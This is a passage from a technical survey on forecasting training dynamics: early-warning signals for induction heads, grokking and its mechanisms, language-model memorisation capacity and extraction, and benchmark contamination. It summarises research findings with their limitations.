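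Context length has opposing effects too. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a minimal artificial task, the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length. On ordinary text, Aoyama and colleagues found that longer passages reduced the number of updates needed. They explain that a longer passage makes the right earlier token harder to find but also supplies more tokens per update and more repetition to learn from.

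No induction heads formed when passages were 16 tokens or shorter. In further experiments with 60 models, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. Reliability mattered more than frequency. When 10% of positions contained a recurrence, heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time. At 10% reliability, heads did not form no matter how often tokens recurred.

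### An early-warning signal and its false alarms

A formula based on settings predicts that an ability will form at the same point in every run with those settings. Howe tried to predict the differences between such runs by watching for the previous-token head, which an induction head depends on. The study is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, and its experiments used tiny models on one graphics card.

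Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers from different seeds on an artificial language with repeated passages. The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when the previous-token score of any first-layer head reached 0.10. Models with earlier alarms also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median alarm came 975 steps before the model learned to copy, which was about 15% of the training time up to when it learned.

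A rule based on training loss had the same rank correlation, even though Howe chose its threshold knowing the results. But it was less useful for prediction, because its median warning was only 50 steps. It mostly detected the change while it was happening.

Howe calibrated a rule on half of the runs, then used it to predict a 300-step window in which each of the other 15 models would learn to copy. All 15 predictions were correct. Howe then applied the rule to new runs without changing it, and it was right for 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

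An alarm also should not go off when the ability will not form. Howe tested this by training ten models on the same language without repetition, so that induction could not develop. None of them triggered the alarm. This was an easy test because nothing in that language rewarded a previous-token head, so the head never formed.

Howe therefore designed a second language in which the next token depends partly on the previous one, so a previous-token head is useful whether or not anything repeats. The alarm went off in all ten runs where induction still could not develop.

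Howe solved this by requiring two signs at the same evaluation, the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the second language and a median warning of 1,900 steps. It gave none in 33 blocked runs across both languages, but the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is still almost 9%.

The 975-step figure also depended on the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. The ratio between their times was steadier. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the ability, so multiplying the alarm step by 1.19 gives a forecast of when the ability will form. Howe tested a range of multipliers, 1.11 to 1.36, on five new runs with a different learning rate, and the ability formed within the predicted range each time.

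For an alarm at step 5,000, that range runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, so its top is 1.2 times its bottom. The slowest of the original 30 models took only 1.3 times as many steps to learn to copy as the fastest. The ratio rule is therefore hardly more precise than the range of past runs for settings that a developer has already tried, but it may also apply to new settings.

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), another unreviewed preprint by a single author, reports a similar ratio, 1.24, for public language models. Dong fitted the ratio to five Pythia models and used it to predict when induction heads would form in six others, with a median error of 5%. However, five of the six were versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated text, with the same batch settings. Howe found that Pythia models with those settings form induction heads at about the same token count, so predicting that count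 every time might have done nearly as well.

Dong presents the result as a counterexample to the finding that timing is random. But Dong did not use the six models to test variation between seeds, and timing can vary randomly between runs and still be predictable within each one. The theory behind the ratio compares the formation of a circuit to a rare chance event, like the first crystal forming in a cooling liquid. It depends on an assumption about training that Dong acknowledges is unproved.

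Public checkpoints are too sparse to settle the question. The runs that Baherwani and colleagues used include ten seeds per model size but no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when induction heads form in Pythia models.

### What a frontier developer would still need

A developer would have to calibrate such an alarm on many smaller runs, including some in which the ability cannot develop, before using it on a frontier model. Howe considers a library of these blocked runs the most useful thing to carry over. Removing repetition from the text is enough to block induction. It is much less clear what to remove to keep a model from learning, for example, to find software vulnerabilities while letting it otherwise train normally.

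The alarm would also need retesting after each change in the training recipe. In separate experiments on grokking, in which a network generalises long after fitting its training data, Howe built an alarm from several signals that gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. It failed when the training method changed, because the signals that had limited false alarms no longer behaved the same way.

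The warning could also be short. If the ratio of 1.19 held for a large model, the alarm for an ability that formed on day 30 of a run would come on about day 25. Abilities can also fade after they form. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training, so a developer would have to keep checking.

The largest gap is that most abilities have no known precursor. Researchers knew to watch for the previous-token head because they had already worked out how induction heads function in small models. The patching method of Baherwani and colleagues, which they tested only on elementary tasks in small models, could suggest which heads to monitor for other abilities, but only after some model has acquired those abilities. A developer would not know which part of the network to monitor for an ability that no existing model has.

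## Grokking: memorising first and generalising later

Grokking, in which a network generalises long after fitting its training data, is a problem for forecasters because the network's test score doesn't predict the improvement until late in training. In one case, researchers have worked out what was changing inside the network before the score improved.

### The first experiments

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One operation was division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and starts again from 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which counts as 1. The researchers trained a network on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries and tested it on the other half. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the training entries were its only source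 of information about how the numbers relate.

The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps but showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000. Its accuracy on the unseen half of the equations became nearly perfect only after almost a million steps. The loss on that half rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, so a developer watching it would have thought the network was getting worse and probably stopped the run.

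The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In another task, networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, and Power and colleagues measured how long they took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen cases. When the training set covered 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% raised the median time by 40–50%. At that rate, cutting it from 30% to 25% would make training take five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen cases rose closer together in time.

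### The circuit behind the flat score

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon fitted these pairs, but it began to solve the rest only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

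By examining the finished network, they found that it adds numbers by rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock face. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. It then combines the two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

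cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. Adding 113 to a number rotates its angle by a whole number of turns, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder.

A single value of k is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while the answer that is 8 too large scores about 1.4.

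Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

They then used the five frequencies to analyse how the network changed during training. The "excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs after the five frequencies are removed from the output, so it measures how well the network can do by memorising. The "restricted loss" is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the rotation circuit works by itself.

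| Stage | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls on training pairs, stays high on test pairs | The network fits the data without the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat on both | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly on test pairs | Parameters shrink sharply as the memorised solution disappears |

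For 8,000 epochs, the circuit grew while the test score stayed flat. The score improved only during the clean-up, because until then the memorised solution interfered with the answers to new pairs.

### Why the network stops memorising

Once the network has fitted its training data, the loss gives it almost no reason to change. In this experiment, the pressure came from weight decay, a regulariser that shrinks every parameter a little at each step:

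θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(uₜ + λθₜ)

Here uₜ is the optimiser's ordinary update and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so weight decay shrank the parameters by 0.1% at each step. A parameter that no longer helped to reduce the loss would halve in about 700 steps. The rotation circuit solves the task with smaller parameters than the memorised solution, so weight decay gradually favours it. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or another regulariser it did not happen.

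That last result doesn't hold for every set-up. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, although adding weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise in their other experiments. Nanda and colleagues mention a proposal that optimiser instabilities can act like a regulariser.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The memorising circuit has to store more with every added example, whereas the rotation circuit works for any number of pairs. Memorising is therefore more efficient when the dataset is below a critical size. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) notes that a network that has grokked can lose its ability to generalise if developers continue to train it on a dataset below this size. Researchers call this "ungrokking".

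*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay to the overall size of the network's parameters. A network generalises well only if its parameters are neither too large nor too small. If they start out too large, the network fits its training data quickly, but the parameters take a long time to shrink into the right range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on mathematical tasks. The delay therefore depends on the training set-up, and developers can sometimes avoid it.

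### How large a model must be to grok

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tried to predict the model size at which the delay begins. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for different prime numbers, with ten seeds at each size. For each combination they measured two times:

- The generalisation time is the number of epochs until the network gets 99% of the unseen equations right.
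- The memorisation time is the number of epochs that a network of the same size takes to fit 99% of an equally large table of random answers, which it can only memorise.

They hypothesise that a network learns whichever solution it can reach sooner. Accuracy on seen and unseen equations rises together if generalising is faster, but the network memorises first and groks later if memorising is faster. The smallest networks learn neither solution.

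Larger networks do both faster, but the memorisation time falls more steeply at first. Song and Ye fitted these formulas to networks with N parameters and primes p from 97 to 139:

generalisation time = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^−0.452 × N^−1.11

memorisation time = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

Here f is the share of the network's estimated storage capacity that the random answers would fill. For p = 113, the formulas give roughly these times:

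| Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 880 | 170 | Generalises without delay |
| 300,000 | 51 | 79 | Memorises first |
| 1 million | 7 | 21 | Memorises first |

Memorising and generalising take the same amount of time at about 240,000 parameters. A network groks only if it can memorise the table faster than it can learn to generalise, which requires more capacity than storing the table does. In the experiments, small networks that could have stored the whole table still generalised immediately.

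Song and Ye used the measured times to predict the threshold, then compared it with the smallest size at which all ten runs showed a delay. Across ten primes, the two had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the prediction was typically 48% too high. Part of the correlation arises because both sizes rise with the prime. The crossing point gave a better prediction than the prime alone, although the researchers fitted and tested both on the same ten cases. The error also changed with the training settings, so anyone using the method would have to recalibrate it for each new set-up.

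The formulas also predict that the delay should disappear for large tables. A larger table takes longer to memorise but fewer epochs to generalise from, so no network of any size should grok consistently above a prime of about 168 (95% range 149 to 193). As predicted, no size that Song and Ye tried at 193, 197 and 199 showed a delay in all ten runs. But they found five cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, which are above the central estimate but within the range.

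If the same competition governs language models, those trained on far more text than they can store should mostly generalise without memorising first. Song and Ye tested only modular arithmetic and name more natural tasks as the next step.

### Does it happen in language models?

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied saw the same roughly 3,800 pairs about 10,000 times before it generalised. A language model reads most of its pretraining text once or a few times, so it has far less opportunity to memorise a text first and find the general pattern later. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking is not a practical concern in training frontier models, because it weakens as datasets grow and attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed. To produce the examples on images and text, researchers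 had to greatly increase the initial values of the network's parameters.

One reply is that a language model may learn to generalise from different kinds of text at different times, so the separate delays would average out in its overall scores. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for such delays in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. In this type of model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and the model uses only some of them for each token.

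Li and colleagues took ten evenly spaced checkpoints from the pretraining run. They examined 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions in each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested whether it answered the questions correctly.

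*Grokking in Pretraining?* found no single moment when the model had memorised most of its data and began to generalise. The study therefore grouped the texts by when the model memorised them and the questions by when its answers became consistently right, then paired groups with similar content. The table shows the four mathematics pairs from the 2026 version of the study.

| Step at which the model had memorised the texts | Step from which it answered the questions consistently | Delay in steps |
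|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues call this "local grokking". The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. They grouped the questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently, so a sudden rise in a group's accuracy follows from the grouping. The checkpoints are also about 120,000 steps apart, so the shortest delay is only one interval.

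The larger problem is the meaning of "memorised". In a run that passes through the data about once, the loss on a text can become low before the model has read it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this low loss reflects what the model has learned from other texts, and that earlier studies might have called it generalisation. Their result may show only that a model becomes good at predicting mathematical text before it can answer mathematics questions. That is a real delay, but it differs from the delay in a network that has memorised its training examples and still fails on new ones of the same kind.

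They also looked for a change inside the model that could explain the delay. For each text, they recorded which experts the model used in each layer. After the loss on the texts had settled, the model began to process different texts with more similar sequences of experts. The difference between these sequences correlated with test accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98 across the four areas, while training loss was not consistently related to accuracy.

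Li and colleagues suggest that developers could use this measure to monitor generalisation without running benchmarks. But they calculated the correlations from at most ten checkpoints, all taken after accuracy had begun to rise steadily. Any quantity that changes steadily over the same period would correlate strongly with accuracy. The expert sequences were also very similar at the start of training, before the model had learned much, so a developer could not interpret a single reading without knowing the earlier ones.

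### A later check on small models

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two more objections to the OLMoE study. Li and colleagues trained each checkpoint further before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone. They also had no set of unseen examples of the same kind as the training data.

Muckatira and colleagues tried to answer both objections with a grammar test made up of pairs of sentences, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They trained models of 35 million to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text, over 2,000 steps. They then searched the training text for the key phrase of each pair, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". They counted a pair as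 seen if its phrase occurred in the text and as unseen otherwise.

Six of the test's 67 sets of sentences met the conditions, including measurable improvement within the 2,000 steps. In five of the six, the main 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on the seen pairs 100 to 900 steps before they did so on the unseen pairs, while the sixth showed no delay. Random divisions of the same pairs did not reproduce the delay. Training loss fell smoothly throughout, while different grammatical rules improved at different times, as the quantisation model would predict.

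This is better evidence of a delay during pretraining than the OLMoE study offers. But the delay is much shorter than in the arithmetic experiments, and it may not result from memorisation. A pair counted as seen if its phrase occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have judged some pairs correctly before it met the phrase. Phrases that occur in web text probably also contain words that are more common, which a model learns sooner, and random divisions do not rule out that explanation. The test also separates memorising from learning the rule less cleanly than a table of sums does, because an unseen pair can follow a rule that the model has met in thousands of other sentences.

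### Training longer on the same text

Grokking might matter more if developers run short of new text and repeat what they have. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that longer training could help with such a shortage, since a model might eventually generalise from a dataset that at first seemed too small. Consistent with this idea, *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that when researchers reused training data for language models, performance rose, fell and then rose again. The paper compares the second rise to grokking but leaves open whether it has the same cause.

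The arithmetic experiments suggest that reaching grokking could take much more training, because near the smallest workable dataset each further cut in data made training much longer. The benefit may also be limited. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) compared transformers before and after grokking on tasks that require combining facts, and found that both followed the same reasoning paths. The grokked models also transferred their skill only partly to new facts. If the training data contained enough examples of facts being combined, a model whose training stopped once it had fitted them did equally well.

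### What a flat test score means for a forecast

The addition experiment shows that a network can make steady progress towards an ability while its test score stays flat, so a forecaster cannot conclude from a flat score that the network is learning nothing. Measuring loss instead of accuracy does not necessarily help, because in the division experiment the loss on unseen equations rose for most of the time before the improvement.

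A flat score also doesn't show that an ability will emerge later. Power and colleagues trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 as well. Even when trained on 95% of the table, these networks only memorised their training examples within the 100,000 steps allowed. After the same number of steps, the network that later learned division had shown little more sign of generalising than these networks had.

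Researchers can use the internal measures to distinguish progress from stagnation only in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues could calculate the restricted and excluded losses because they had already found the five frequencies in the finished network, and they say they cannot predict when the change will come. Warning methods that do not depend on a finished model are still at an early stage, as Howe's experiments showed. Jeffares and van der Schaar have doubts about grokking itself, but they see the search for better measures of internal progress as one of the useful things to come out of it.

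None of these experiments shows that a frontier model is likely to gain a major ability after a long plateau. The clearest cases involve tiny networks trained thousands of times on the same few thousand examples. The largest language model examined has 7 billion parameters, and the evidence from it allows other explanations. The experiments do not rule out delayed gains in particular skills, especially in later training stages that make several passes over a small dataset. To test for such gains, researchers would need closely spaced checkpoints of a large model, a record of the data it had been trained on by each checkpoint, and test examples of the same kind that were not in that data.

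## How much language models memorise as they grow

Unlike the networks in the grokking experiments, a language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times, yet it can reproduce some passages word for word. Forecasters care about this because a model that has memorised test questions gets a misleading score. Developers also want to know in advance whether a model will repeat private or copyrighted text.

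### Two measures of memorisation

The older measure is verbatim extraction. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a passage as extractable if the model, picking its most likely token at every step, reproduces it exactly when given the tokens that preceded it in the training data.

Extraction alone cannot separate memorisation from general knowledge. A model that continues "1, 2, 3, 4" with "5, 6, 7" may never have read that particular sequence. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore subtract what a model could know from general patterns. They rely on a link between prediction and compression: if a model gives a text probability p, a compression program that uses the model can store the text in about −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that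 stands for general knowledge of the language:

unintended memorisation of x = log₂ ( max[p_model(x), p_reference(x)] / p_reference(x) )

If encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If encoding takes 200 bits or more with the trained model, the measured memorisation is zero. This measurement depends on the reference model, which for ordinary text is usually a larger model trained on much more data.

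### Capacity in bits per parameter

Random strings avoid the choice of reference because they contain no general patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues built strings of S = 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of V = 2,048. A dataset of N strings contains

N × S × log₂ V bits

or 704 bits per string. Subtracting the number of bits the trained model needs to encode the dataset gives the amount it has memorised.

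Each model trained for a million steps. Models memorised small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total amount stored levelled off at a maximum, the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the capacity was 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. With 2,048 strings per batch, each string in a dataset of that size would appear about 57,000 times during training.

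Capacity averaged about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not store data. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings.

Morris and colleagues studied hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but measured capacity only in those with up to about 20 million. They used the larger models to test a related forecast of how well an observer can tell from the loss whether a text was in the training data. They fitted a formula based on the ratio of capacity to dataset size, then used it to predict scores for models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters on three datasets each. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect identification. Four of the six predictions were within about 0.03 of the measured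 score. The other two, both 0.75, were too high by 0.04 and 0.09.

### How much of a training set fits

A model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, its developer would train it on 30 billion tokens, which is about 120 gigabytes of text at four characters per token. A strong language model with a loss of 1.9 nats per token could compress that text to 2.7 bits per token, or about 10 gigabytes, which is still 15 times the capacity of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

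The gap is far wider for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It would have a capacity of 3.6 gigabytes, while its 15 trillion training tokens come to about 60 terabytes of text, or 5 terabytes after the same compression. That is one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens. But this average is a poor guide to any single passage, because a model can store some texts completely and nothing specific about most others.

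Morris and colleagues trained models on deduplicated 64-token passages of web text. Unintended memorisation rose as the dataset grew, then fell once the data exceeded the model's capacity. They argue that the model replaces details of individual passages with patterns that help predict many passages. Part of the fall may come from how memorisation is measured. A passage counts as zero if the model predicts it worse than a larger reference model does, and a small model trained on more text eventually does worse on most passages.

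The extraction results support this explanation. Models trained on very little data could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens, but with enough data, they completed training passages about as often as passages they weren't trained on.

Some passages remained exceptions. A model with 20 million parameters, trained past its capacity on mostly English text, memorised passages with rare words the most. Seventeen of the 20 most memorised passages contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage from a single token.

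### Double descent

The capacity threshold also helps explain double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model or its training set grows. Morris and colleagues measured dataset size and model capacity in bits, so they could compare the two directly. Test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it.

One theory is that when the dataset is below the threshold, a model can lower its training loss by storing each passage separately, which does not help with new text. Above the threshold, the model no longer has room to do this, so it has to use information that many passages share. Morris and colleagues call this change "grokking", but it happens as datasets grow, whereas the delayed generalisation in the arithmetic experiments happens within a single training run.

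At 2.7 bits per token, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would reach its threshold at about 2 billion tokens, or 1.3 per parameter. A pretraining run with 20 tokens per parameter is well past that point. This may be one reason loss follows a smooth curve in such runs, since the Chinchilla formula has no term that could make loss rise with more data. A later stage with many passes over a small dataset could fall below the threshold, so forecasters can't assume the same smooth curve there.

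### Why other experiments give other constants

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter does not hold for all transformers. In their 2026 grokking study, Song and Ye measured about 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer models. They counted only the information in one random label per example, whereas Morris and colleagues counted all 64 tokens of every string. The models also differed in design and training, so the two studies do not show which difference matters most.

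How much a model memorises depends heavily on how long it trains. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, describe earlier experiments in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100. Another group estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a large public database of facts. The group based its estimate on 50 to 200 passes through the data, although its own analysis showed recall improving for up to 1,000 passes.

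*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a similar dependence for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of an existing model. An adapter on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter. On several smaller models, measured memorisation was zero for the largest dataset, because the adapter had learned which tokens were common but had not memorised any string within 16,000 steps.

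Basareh and colleagues also dispute that capacity grows in proportion to model size. They trained tiny transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. They tuned the hyperparameters extensively and repeated each fact up to 40,000 times during training. The width a one-layer model needed to recall every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could store many more.

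The headline result excludes the embedding table, which holds a vector for every entity and relation and grows with the number of facts. If the table grows in proportion to the number of facts, the total number of parameters grows slightly faster than the number of facts. The number of bits needed to specify the facts also grows slightly faster, because each answer comes from a longer list of entities. The result is therefore compatible with the whole model storing a roughly constant number of bits per parameter.

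*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to estimate the size of closed models from the facts they have memorised, citing a range of 2 to 4 bits of stored knowledge per parameter. Even if that range is right, two models that store the same amount of knowledge could differ in size by a factor of two.

### When the smaller model extrapolates

If limited capacity forces a model to find general patterns, a larger model might generalise worse on the same data. Barron and White (2025) report such a case in *Too Big to Think*. They trained character-level transformers to add and subtract the numbers 0 to 9, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. In separate runs, the models learned the capitals of 50 places. The parameter counts below are for the arithmetic models.

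| Parameters | Correct on the omitted problems | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

When Barron and White trained models on both tasks together, none solved the omitted problems. Training the largest model for 1.5 million iterations did not help, so they saw no sign of delayed generalisation.

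The experiment is weak evidence about language models. The 40 attempts covered only four problems, with ten tries at each. The smallest model had not learned a general method of arithmetic. On problems with numbers up to 19, it solved none of the new additions and 4.75% of the new subtractions.

A lack of capacity to memorise may not explain its success either. The answers to the 196 training problems contain at most about 830 bits, while 1,460 parameters could hold about 5,300 bits at 3.6 bits each. Song and Ye's small networks also generalised despite having room to memorise.

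These tasks also have less data relative to model capacity than pretraining does. A model with 10 million parameters can easily store 196 sums, but no current language model can store its whole training set. The result is more relevant to training a large model repeatedly on a few hundred examples, where a higher training score may reflect only memorisation.

### Extraction rises with size, repetition and prompt length

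Carlini and colleagues studied four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They gave each model part of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. In a sample with many repeated passages, every tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed this way by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the logarithm of both the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. The largest model completed 33% of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token one.

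To check how much of this was ordinary prediction, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages and a GPT-2 model of similar size completed about 6%, so most of the difference came from memorisation.

The percentages are high partly because of how the passages were chosen. Given a long prompt, the 6-billion-parameter model completed about 7% of passages sampled at random from the Pile, and the smallest model completed 4%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the dataset.

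Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation also rose with model size in other model families, but at very different levels. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated dataset that partly overlapped with the Pile. Even the OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. They could not tell whether careful data preparation or the difference in data was responsible. Forecasting how much a model will memorise therefore requires measurements from smaller models in the same family, trained on the same data.

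### Predicting which passages a model will memorise

A developer worried about a particular medical record needs to predict whether a model will memorise that record, as well as how much it will memorise in total. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of predicting which passages the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorise. One used smaller Pythia models trained on the same text, and the other used early checkpoints of the large model. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

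Precision is the share of passages the predictor memorised that the final model also memorised. Recall is the share of passages the final model memorised that the predictor had already memorised. The compute shares are approximate, and the checkpoint results cover only the text the model had read by the first checkpoint.

| Predictor | Share of the final model's training compute | Precision | Recall |
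|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million parameters | 3% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12 billion, first checkpoint | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12 billion, fifth checkpoint | 72% | 91.6% | 80.9% |
| 12 billion, sixth checkpoint | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

If a small model has memorised a passage, the large one probably will too, but the large model also memorises many passages that the small one doesn't. Of 1,000 passages that the large model memorises, predictions based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model would miss 446. Predictions based on the large model's own first checkpoint would miss 500, despite taking slightly more compute. Biderman and colleagues reported much higher recall for checkpoints in an earlier draft, but corrected it after finding an error in their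 code.

The total amount a model memorises is easier to predict than which passages it memorises. In the GPT-Neo family, the total rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of model size, though the fit covers only four models. A developer could not have used that trend to predict which additional passages the next model would memorise.

A less strict measure might give earlier warning. *Don't Forget!* (2026) tracks individual tokens in Pythia instead of requiring 32 correct tokens in a row. On this measure, the model already reproduced more than 80% of the memorised sequences by step 10,000 of 143,000, before exact extraction. But it also reproduced over 40% of the control sequences, which suggests that a simple threshold could raise many false alarms.

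### What controlled insertions added

In ordinary training data, repeated passages may also be easier to predict, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of repetition. To avoid this problem, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book extracts, invented biographies and test questions at random into the training text, with up to 256 copies of each. The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

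Larger models memorised passages from fewer copies, in line with the earlier results. But with the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion on nearly every test. So when a developer increases both model size and training data, the two changes have opposite effects on memorisation.

Memorisation also depended on when passages appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only in the first quarter of a run, the final model did not retain them. Passages inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread over the whole run. *Pythia* (2023) had reported that a passage's position in the training order made no difference. The results may be compatible, since a naturally occurring passage can have copies throughout the data, whereas all the copies in the Hubble timing experiments fell within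 one period.

The measured amount of memorisation also depended on the test used. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on less text gave personal details with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt included most of the biography, but did much worse if given only the person's name. For some passages with four copies, loss revealed memorisation that an exact-match test missed.

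### Leaked test questions

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions. On three benchmarks, including HellaSwag, a single copy of a question in the training data was enough to raise the Hubble models' accuracy on that question. The models hardly improved on other questions from the same benchmarks, and on one benchmark they got worse.

Repetition can make the effect much larger. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, inserted up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, into the training data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost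 zero.

Someone who saw only the original scores could mistake this jump for a sudden gain in mathematical ability. Contamination also distorts trends across model sizes, because the same number of copies of the test reduced test loss by a larger proportion in larger models. A forecaster who fitted a curve to these results would overestimate how much size improves mathematical skill.

The loss forecast can also fail. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a scaling law to uncontaminated models and estimated an irreducible loss of 3.594 on the test. Almost all models trained with even one copy of the test had a lower loss than that. Taken literally, this means that one copy lowered the loss more than unlimited compute would have without it. But the estimate comes from five small models, and small runs measure irreducible loss less accurately than the scaling law's other constants, so this comparison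 is less certain than the effect of many copies.

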